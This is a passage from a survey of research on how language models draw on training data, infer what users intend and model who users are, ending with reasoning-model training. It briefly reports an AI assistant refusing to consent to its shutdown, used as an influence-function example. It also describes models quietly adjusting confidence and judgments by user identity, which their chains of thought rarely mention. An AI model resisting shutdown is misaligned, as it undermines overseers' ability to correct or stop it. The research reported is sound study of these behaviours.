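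The analogy also allows for real learning. Chiang notes that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3 had evidently not done this, since it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right. Chiang proposed that the analogy would stop applying once models could write text good enough to train new models. Developers now routinely train models on other models' output, as Liu and colleagues did with their teacher models. By this test the analogy is out of date as a general account, although it still describes many errors about obscure facts.

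### Recall, paraphrase and generalization

An answer can depend on the training text in several ways. In verbatim recall, the model reproduces a run of tokens from a document, as when it recites a famous poem. In paraphrase, it gives the document's content in other words. In generalization, it produces something that no document contains, such as the answer to a new sum. Searching the training text for exact strings can detect verbatim recall, but it finds no match in the other two cases, so it cannot distinguish paraphrase from generalization.

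Removing documents and retraining the model would be more informative. If the model can no longer give the answer after one encyclopedia article is removed, it depended on that article, even if it worded the answer differently. If removing any one document makes no difference but removing a thousand worked examples does, the model probably generalized from those examples. Retraining a large model for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

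### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a document $d$ and an answer whose log-probability is $f$, the influence is

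$$I(d) = -\,\nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The calculation has three parts:

1. The document's gradient, $\nabla L(d)$, gives the change in the loss on that document for a small change in each parameter. Training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
2. The curvature, $H$, describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change. In some directions a small step would make many other predictions worse, so the parameters hardly move. In others they can move a long way at little cost. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks or stretches the push accordingly.
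3. The answer's gradient, $\nabla f$, gives the direction that makes the answer more probable. Multiplying its entries by those of the corrected push and adding them up gives the influence.

In a model with only two parameters, the answer's gradient might be (1, 1), while document A pushes the parameters by (2, 1) and document B by (3, 0). Without the curvature, both documents score 3. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing by it changes A's push to (0.2, 1) and B's to (0.3, 0), so A's influence is 1.2 and B's is 0.3.

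The curvature table for 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which no computer could store. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated the layers as independent, included only the feed-forward parts, and replaced each layer's table with much smaller ones. They also needed a gradient for every document they considered, so they searched only part of the pretraining text, typically 10 million passages or more.

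The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop well before that. The estimate therefore describes only how the finished model would respond to a little more weight on the document if it were kept close to its present parameters and outputs. On models of up to 810 million parameters, the estimates agreed reasonably well with direct calculations of this response. Grosse and colleagues did not test how closely the response matches a document's effect over a whole training run. They expect the method to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of new circuits.

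### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, the smallest with 810 million parameters. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, had little in common with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer talks with the crew as they prepare to leave it, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

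A math problem about selling clips gave a similar contrast. The most influential passage for the smallest model came from a legal dispute over the clips on an elevator, while the one for the largest model worked through a similar math problem about friends. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the influential English passages still had an effect, especially in larger models.

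Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that if a model spliced training passages together, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as its answer. The results do not fit this. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. But in the largest model, no passage for the eight queries shown had an influence above 1, and even values above 0.1 were rare. An influence of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. A whole reply is so improbable to begin with that its wording must have come from many passages together.

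The models generalized poorly when the order of phrases was reversed. Passages had a noticeable influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", a passage that gave the name before the office had almost no influence. Next-token training could explain this, because it rewards predicting the name from the office only where the text has them in that order.

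All these results concern pretrained models, while the shutdown reply came from a larger model that had also been post-trained. The results can explain how a model became able to give such a reply, but not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. Two models from the company Cohere each answered 40 factual questions and 40 math problems, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers, then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents.

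| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Math problems | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. The documents did contain some answers for the math problems. A search beyond the top 500 found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but the models did not seem to depend on them.

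The influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. For each of the 20 slope problems, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, whereas the documents that helped with factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. For these tasks, the models seem to have learned something closer to Chiang's calculator than to a blurry copy of worked sums.

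The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues concede that rare documents outside the sample might contain the answers and matter more, but they consider this very unlikely for sums with small numbers. The problems were also easy, chosen because the models solved at least 80% of that type.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and searched all 365 million passages of its training text. For 5,415 facts, they compared their influence method with BM25, an ordinary search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method.

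They then gave the finished model one more training step on each passage the methods had found. Passages from the influence method raised the correct answer's probability by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages from BM25. So the passages that most affect an answer are often not the ones that state the fact. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about an American professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

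This comparison favors influence methods because a small training step changes the answer's probability by roughly the product of the two gradients, which is close to what those methods calculate. The comparison measures what would affect the finished model, and a passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect by the end. Chang and colleagues suspect this is why they found fewer passages stating the most common facts.

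### Testing the estimates

Researchers can test influence estimates more strictly if they already know which documents taught a model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. For the cases that only the model with those sentences got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed from the other model's training text.

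For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top sentences matched. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although the keyword-search method BM25 found matching sentences perfectly. For facts, at most 35% matched for a model trained on one body of text and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Some sentences that didn't match may still have helped. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself".

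Facts that appear in many documents are especially hard to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts and varied the number of documents that stated each one. The method of Grosse and colleagues found the right document 70% of the time when one document stated the fact, but found 45% of the right documents when 50 did. The success rate of TRAK, another influence method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

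Yu and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the loss. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1 - p}\right)$$

If the model has learned a fact so well that $p$ is 0.99, the factor $1 - p$ is only 0.01, so the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. Averaging over the rest of the document reduces their contribution further. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of the right documents that several methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

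BM25 also did well in their tests because the invented names were easy to match, but it does worse when the wording differs. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and disguised many of the questions, for example by swapping content words for unrelated ones. The best of eleven text-search methods placed a true source in its top ten for 37.3% of the answers. A program trained for the task reached 52.2%.

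Influence estimates are more useful for large groups of documents. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside all sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and trained the model again. This reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 comparable random sentences did, for every pattern in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

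The effect was smaller in a larger model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, sorted 5.68 million documents by topic and format and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget the groups with the most influence on a given test. On a test of social reasoning, this reduced accuracy by 1.60 percentage points more than forgetting random documents from the same topics did. The difference was close to zero on three other tests, and on one of those, forgetting the random documents reduced accuracy more.

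Filtering training data by individual document scores can also work poorly. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin et al., 2026) describes an attempt by other researchers to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest toxicity scores reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Targeting about 2% of the tokens instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

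An influence ranking is therefore fairly good evidence of what kinds of text support an ability, but weak evidence that a particular document is the source of a particular fact. The full retraining checks used models far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter one, so confidence in the most striking examples from Grosse and colleagues depends partly on extrapolation. Scores for single documents can also miss the combined effect of a set. Later experiments found that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's general behavior.

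### Likely answers and correct answers

Researchers can sometimes see the effect of common text on an answer without tracing any documents. The cipher rot-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so every message has exactly one correct decoding, and the likelihood of the decoded sentence should not affect accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

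GPT-4 also failed on a medium-probability sentence, "All escalation of functions had to be based on his focus", writing "conflicts" for "functions" and "proofs" for "focus". "Conflicts" has as many letters as "functions" and the same third, sixth and ninth letters, so GPT-4 may have recovered part of the word and filled in the rest with something more common.

Bayes' rule describes how this can happen. If the model's partial decoding favors "functions" by 5 to 1, but "conflicts" is 20 times as likely in such a sentence, the combined odds are 4 to 1 for "conflicts". If the model could decode every letter with certainty, word frequency would make no difference.

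GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers better when it wrote out the steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that with an ordinary prompt, GPT-4's accuracy was zero for most of the 25 possible shifts of the alphabet, but with a chain of thought it averaged 32% across all 25. These figures are out of date, since current models solve much harder ciphers. As a model learns to decode reliably, the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely sentences must shrink, but the same preference for common text can still affect tasks where the model's steps are uncertain.

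### Facts seen once

For some questions, a model can rely only on what is common in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the resulting errors are ordinary statistical mistakes. Any language model can be used as a classifier that counts a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model rarely wrote false statements, this classifier would rarely be wrong. So where the training data gives no way to tell true statements from false ones, a model that answers anyway must make errors.

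Birthdays are a good example because no rule predicts them. Imagine a training text with 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 of which are the only mention for that person. If one of those 200 were removed, the other 999 would contain no information about that person's birthday. About 20% of new questions of the same kind should therefore concern birthdays missing from the text, and a base model that always answers will get about that many wrong, apart from the occasional lucky guess. The number of facts mentioned once indicates how many were never mentioned. The wrong answers need not be about the 200 people themselves, whose birthdays the model may have memorized.

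An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived a minimum rate of false statements that applies even under ideal conditions. Chiang's analogy does not cover these errors. Even a model with unlimited space would make them, because the missing birthdays were never in its training text.

A model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", and researchers have found a circuit inside a Claude model that suppresses guesses. But most tests discourage this caution, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average −0.4 points, and declining would be better. Guessing would then raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above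 50%, or above 75% if a wrong answer lost three points. Developers choose and train models to do well on these tests, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination.

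## 2024 to 2026: what a model infers about the person asking

Training text supplies the facts and methods a model can use in an answer, but which of them help depends on what the user wants. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) describes a traveler who needs to reach another airport terminal quickly. The traveler might ask for a shortcut, remark that Terminal B is very far away, or ask how to get to the gate for flight 718. All three messages have the same intent, meaning what the sender is trying to achieve. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners infer the intent from the words by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. Telling someone at an information desk that Terminal B is far away would be pointless unless the speaker wanted help getting there.

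Bender and Koller defined meaning partly in terms of intent, and concluded that a model could not learn to recover intent from text alone. Later researchers set that argument aside and tested whether models' answers follow the sender's intent, and whether anything inside the models represents it.

### Why these words and not others

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, describe the reasoning of a good listener roughly as follows: if the speaker had meant X, they would probably have said Y, but they said Z, so X is less likely. The standard formal version is the Rational Speech Act framework, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It starts with a listener who takes every message $u$ literally and gives each meaning $m$ a probability $L_0(m \mid u)$. A speaker then prefers messages that would lead this literal listener to the right meaning:

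$$S(u \mid m) = \frac{L_0(m \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} L_0(m \mid u')}$$

The real listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker, where $P(m)$ is how common each meaning is to begin with:

$$L(m \mid u) = \frac{S(u \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} S(u \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

Suppose someone shares an essay with a chatbot and wants either praise or criticism. They can write "Here's my essay" or "What should I fix in my essay?" "Here's my essay" fits both wishes, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5, while the question fits only a wish for criticism. Someone who wants praise will therefore always write "Here's my essay", and someone who wants criticism will write it with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If both wishes are equally common, a listener who receives "Here's my essay" should give praise a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75, because someone who wanted criticism would more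 likely have asked what to fix.

The result depends heavily on what the listener assumes. If 90% of people who share essays with a chatbot want criticism, the probability that the sender wants praise falls to 0.25. If equal numbers want praise and criticism, but the sender could also have written "Just be happy for me", the probability returns to 0.5, because people who want praise, like those who want criticism, now have a clearer way to say so. The calculation uses the same rule as inferring a task from examples in the prompt, but it also accounts for how a person chooses their words.

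A formula can predict what a listener concludes without describing how the listener reached it. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested models on a party game in which a player uses a clue to guess a hidden number between 0 and 100. On a scale from "hot" to "cold", people given the clue "early winter" guessed 76 on average, and the hidden number was 70. The strongest models were nearly as accurate as people when they guessed directly, without the speaker-listener calculation. Adding the calculation did not significantly improve the guesses, but it helped considerably when models had to choose the clues.

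One explanation is that strong models already do something equivalent when they interpret a clue. Another is that they learned from text what people usually mean by such phrases, and don't consider what else the speaker could have said. We can't tell which is right from accuracy alone. The models' guesses also varied less than people's, so the match was incomplete even in behavior.

Training a model to compare alternatives seems to help somewhat. Park and colleagues had two Qwen3 models write their own practice problems about implied meaning, with reasoning about what the speaker might have said instead, and then trained the models on them. Accuracy on three tests rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Training on the same kind of problems without the comparison step produced smaller gains. On one test,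 the smaller model went from 73.4% to 77.5% without the comparison and to 80.5% with it, but the margin of error was about 3 points, so that test alone doesn't establish that the comparison step helped.

### When an answer changes, what changed it?

A model may answer well because the wording is familiar rather than because it recognized the intent, so Kunievsky and Evans compared many answers. They wrote 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance, and made 12 versions of each by changing a key value, such as the income in a question about taxes. They treated each version as a separate intent. They produced 10 phrasings of every question by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. Five models answered each prompt up to 25 times.

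The method splits the variation in a model's answers $v$ into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[v \mid \text{intent}]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(E[v \mid \text{prompt}] \mid \text{intent})\big]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(v \mid \text{prompt})\big]}_{\text{chance}}$$

Suppose a model estimates the duration of a short drive and a long one, answering twice for each of two phrasings. For the short drive, it answers 18 and 22 minutes with one phrasing, and 22 and 26 with the other. For the long drive, every answer is 20 minutes higher. The averages for the two drives are 22 and 42 minutes, each 10 minutes from the overall average, which contributes a variance of 100. Phrasing moves the average by 2 minutes either way, which adds 4, and repeated answers to the same prompt also differ by 2 minutes either way, which adds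 another 4. Intent, meaning which drive the user is asking about, therefore accounts for 100 of the total variance of 108, or about 93%.

In the actual test, intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers of the two smallest Llama models and about 50% in those of the three larger ones. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so size was not the only factor. Phrasing also had a larger effect relative to intent in the larger models. The small models' answers varied so much by chance that neither phrasing nor intent had much effect.

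Kunievsky and Evans measure consistency, so a model that always gave the same wrong estimate for each intent would score very well. Their notion of intent is also narrow. A question about a different income literally asks for something different, so a model can do well on this test without inferring anything unstated.

### Filling gaps, and learning when not to

Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning without taking back what they literally said. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) built a test around this idea in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. A model receives instructions for stacking colored blocks, some of which leave out a color or number. If an instruction asks for a stack of three green blocks and then a yellow stack beside it, the natural guess is that the yellow stack also has three blocks. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when this kind of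 guess is right. With the other, Literal Lisa, the guess is wrong in 8 of 12 such instructions. After each attempt the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn which speaker's missing details it can reliably guess.

The models filled the gaps sensibly without any examples. With Pia, GPT-5.1 chose the natural interpretation 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less confident in their guesses, by 0.6 and 0.28 points on a four-point scale, while Claude's confidence ratings changed by only 0.1 points.

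In another version, the model could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $20p - 10$ points on average, while asking and then building correctly scores 5, so guessing is better only if $p$ is above 0.75. A model that had learned the difference would guess with Pia and ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

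| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence more than the others, but it never asked Lisa a question. Gemini asked questions nearly every time, regardless of who was speaking. In a related experiment, people who asked questions did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

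When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models' answers correctly described Pia as easier to follow but attributed the difference to Lisa leaving out more information. In fact, both left out the same amount. The failure to identify the cause may be why the models didn't base a strategy on the difference. These models are about a year old, and a game with explicit prices for questions is unlike most conversations. Still, the gap between the confidence ratings and the questions suggests that information about a speaker can affect one kind of output and have little effect on another.

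### The birdhouse experiment

In an experiment from July 2026, Kwon looked for this kind of gap inside models (*They Infer What You Meant*, 2026). Kwon wrote messages in which someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or an evaluation. In one pair, both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but one begins with the sender saying they are proud of it and the other with a request to be blunt about its flaws. Kwon combined 60 objects with eight phrasings of each wish.

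Kwon recorded the model's activity just before the reply and trained a probe to tell the two wishes apart. The words just before that point are the same in both messages, so any difference must have come from the opening through attention. Kwon trained the probe on seven phrasings and tested it on the eighth, so it could not succeed by recognizing particular words. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about chance.

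A probe with perfect accuracy might still be detecting something simpler than intent. Kwon checked several possibilities:

- The messages that wanted an evaluation contained a request, and the others did not. When both kinds contained one, such as a plea to just celebrate, peak accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts.
- The sender had stated the wish. When the message only hinted at it, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio, accuracy was 0.87 to 0.95 in six models, against 0.65 for word counts.
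- A birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. A probe trained only on warm messages still scored 0.63 to 0.83 on neutral ones, which is above chance but far from perfect.

The base versions of two of the models gave 0.99, so the distinction came from pretraining. This supports Andreas's claim that a model learns to represent the goals of the people whose text it predicts.

When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B simply acknowledged the achievement in only 65% of its replies. The rest offered feedback or help that the sender hadn't asked for. This differs from sycophancy because the model did not give the user what they hoped for. Kwon then took a direction from the weights of a probe trained at layer 30 and added it to the residual stream at that layer, and the share of replies that matched the sender's wish rose to 98%. Three people judged a sample of replies without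 knowing which ones were produced with the added direction, and they found a similar increase, from 71% to 100%.

The failure did not appear in every model:

| Model | Respected the wish by default | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

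The probe reached 1.00 in all six models, so the difference isn't explained by some models lacking the information. Size doesn't fully explain it either, since Phi-3.5-mini had the best default score and is one of the smallest models in the table. Kwon used a test specified in advance to try to predict the pattern from the geometry of the models' activity, but the result was inconclusive.

When Qwen2.5-3B was told explicitly what the sender wanted, 93% of its replies respected the wish, almost as many as with the intervention. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for made the results worse, and only 45% of replies respected the wish. Kwon suggests that the model treated the instruction as permission to help.

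The evidence is mixed on whether the intervention acted on the model's representation of intent. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect, but the closest fell short by only one reply out of 24. The direction used in the intervention was almost unrelated to one that separated replies with feedback from replies without it. But the intervention also suppressed criticism that senders had explicitly requested, which fell from 77% of replies to 7% in Qwen2.5-3B. That would happen whether the intervention replaced the represented intent or merely discouraged feedback. In longer replies, the same model drifted back toward giving advice.

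The probe was already perfect at layer 24, but adding a direction there left the score at 67%, while adding one at layer 28 brought it to 100%. Kwon takes this to mean that the model represents the wish several layers before using it, but concedes that the same lag might appear for information a model does act on. Even a perfect probe doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to a wish. In the essay example, a listener could tell the two kinds of sender apart and still offer criticism because most people want it.

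All six models are small and open. A 32-billion-parameter model respected the wish 78% of the time. Most of the evidence concerns a single contrast, though Kwon repeated the main result in Qwen2.5-3B with people who wanted to vent rather than get advice. For the subtler contrast between wanting support and wanting help, probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, but the intervention did no better than random directions. Kwon doesn't claim that holding back feedback is always right, since a friendly reader might well offer a suggestion.

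### From a single wish to a user model

Researchers use the term "user model" for everything a language model represents about the person it is answering, including intent, which can change with every message, and more stable traits such as age and education. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes to read an open chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and built a dashboard that displayed these estimates beside the conversation. Users could change an estimate and see how the answers changed.

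*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) points out that a language model had written the example conversations in the training data, and that it often conveyed a user's traits through stereotypes. The probes could therefore have learned to recognize the stereotypes.

A method from September 2026 takes the model's own answers as the standard instead. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it Belief Self-Distillation in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They use "belief" for the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question about the user, which may have little to do with who the user really is. The method works as follows:

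1. A model reads a conversation and answers questions about the user. Averaging over several orders of the options reduces any preference for a particular letter.
2. A "read map", the matrix $A$, compresses the model's activity at the end of the conversation, $h_{\text{chat}}$, into a list of 128 numbers, $v$.
3. A second copy of the model gets the same questions but not the conversation. A "write map", the matrix $B$, turns the 128 numbers into a change in this copy's activity, $h_{\text{question}}$.
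4. Training adjusts only the two maps until the second copy's answers match those of the first.

In symbols,

$$v = A\,h_{\text{chat}}, \qquad h'_{\text{question}} = h_{\text{question}} + B\,v$$

The second copy doesn't receive the conversation, so its only information about this particular user comes from those 128 numbers, which replace 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Holmov and colleagues trained the maps on about 50,000 conversations and prompts, with questions on 13 attributes, including gender, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI. Probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's answers nearly as well as probes on the full activity.

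The researchers also used the write map to change the model's beliefs. To turn "male" into "female", they took the difference between the average lists for the two and added it through the write map. In Llama-3.1-8B, such changes switched the model's answer to the chosen value 78% of the time. The rate was 21% for ordinary steering, which adds the difference between the averages of the full activity, and 13% for a random direction. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

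Holmov and colleagues measured these flips with the same kind of multiple-choice questions they had used to train the maps, which favors their method. The result shows that they could control what the model says about the user, but it is weaker evidence that they could control how the model treats the user. They give examples of the model treating the user differently, such as a story whose protagonist changed. They also found that the intent a model infers affects whether it refuses a request.

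Editing one attribute also flipped answers about the other 12, on average 37% of the time. Some of these flips may reflect real associations, since income and education go together in most text. Even so, a change in behavior after an edit to one attribute could come from a change in another.

The user model keeps changing during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that when someone from a different age group took over a chat, the model's internal estimate usually adjusted to the new user within one or two turns. If the new user announced the change, it adjusted immediately.

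### Stereotypes and mistaken identities

A model that infers traits from small clues will often be wrong about individuals. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this with simulated conversations in which the user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or personal traits. When the topics matched stereotypes about Asian people, a probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

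It helped when users stated facts about themselves, but not always. When users gave their gender at the start of a conversation and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another gender, Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. For users who said they were non-binary or white, Gemma's probe favored the stereotyped group over the stated one.

Asking the models directly revealed almost none of these inferences. When users asked questions such as "What is my race?" without having stated the answer, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture".

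The probe figures need some caution because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on introductions in which users stated their traits outright. Similar probes built by Holmov and colleagues scored 0.99 on other outright statements but only 0.43 on traits the model had inferred from natural conversations. So a model may represent "the user said she is a woman" differently from "the user is probably a woman". The stories and recommendations are better evidence that the inferences matter, because they don't depend on a probe.

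In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that were the same except for clues about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In all five models tested, clues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations, while clues suggesting a white user did not, possibly because the default recommendations already fit that group. The more the clues changed a model's internal activity, the more its recommendations tended to change, with correlations as high as 0.87.

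That correlation did not show that the activity caused the change, so Yan and colleagues also removed the direction associated with a clue while the model wrote its answer. This could suppress the clue's effect, and it often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally made the recommendations more stereotyped. But when a conversation contained clues about two traits, they could remove one influence and leave the other intact only in some models and for some traits. As in Kwon's experiment, the output also did not simply follow the representation. Two clues together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects, even though their internal signals largely added up.

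Removing a model's inference about a user can be harder than replacing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer models toward the group a user had named. When the user had named no group and the researchers steered the models toward "no information", their answers often mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

### Adapting without saying so

Large commercial models can sometimes recognize a particular person, for example from the user's email address, which the programming tool Claude Code places in the prompt. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 different user identities, such as grading an answer or estimating the chance of solving a hard problem. For well-known people in AI, the models reported confidence about 1.5 percentage points lower and gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

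The effects for a few people were much larger than the averages. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Compared with requests from ordinary users, Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often when they came from Askell and 14 points more often when they came from Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus story. Zhong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a developer trained any of this on purpose. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full test of another developer's model, GLM-5.2, the largest effects were for different people, and Askell ranked 45th.

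References to the user's identity were rare in the models' chain of thought. They appeared in 0.84% of trials in the main experiment. In the comparison of 24 models, they appeared in 30% of trials for the older Claude Opus 4.5 and in less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Zhong and colleagues could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning, and these may have left out some references.

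A model that doesn't mention the influence of an email address isn't necessarily concealing it. The model's layers can use the address without producing a sentence about it, just as a person's accent can affect how a listener judges them without the listener thinking about it. The drop in confidence persisted when Zhong and colleagues turned off the written reasoning, so at least part of the adaptation doesn't depend on anything the model writes down.

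## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and training on results

Written reasoning, which Zhong and colleagues turned off in their experiment, became a standard feature of language models after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. People now call such systems reasoning models. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

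OpenAI did not publish most of its method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in the report on DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, called R1-Zero, the company trained a base model without example answers. Simple rules checked whether the final answer to a math problem was right or a program passed its tests, and whether the text had the expected layout. DeepSeek used no reward model and did not score the intermediate steps. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

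### One update

DeepSeek's method compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model answers eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

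For the two right answers this is 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and for the six wrong ones it is −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Leaving out some terms that keep the change small, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log p(x_{i,t} \mid \text{everything before it})$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$. Every token in a right answer becomes more likely in its place, and every token in a wrong answer less likely.

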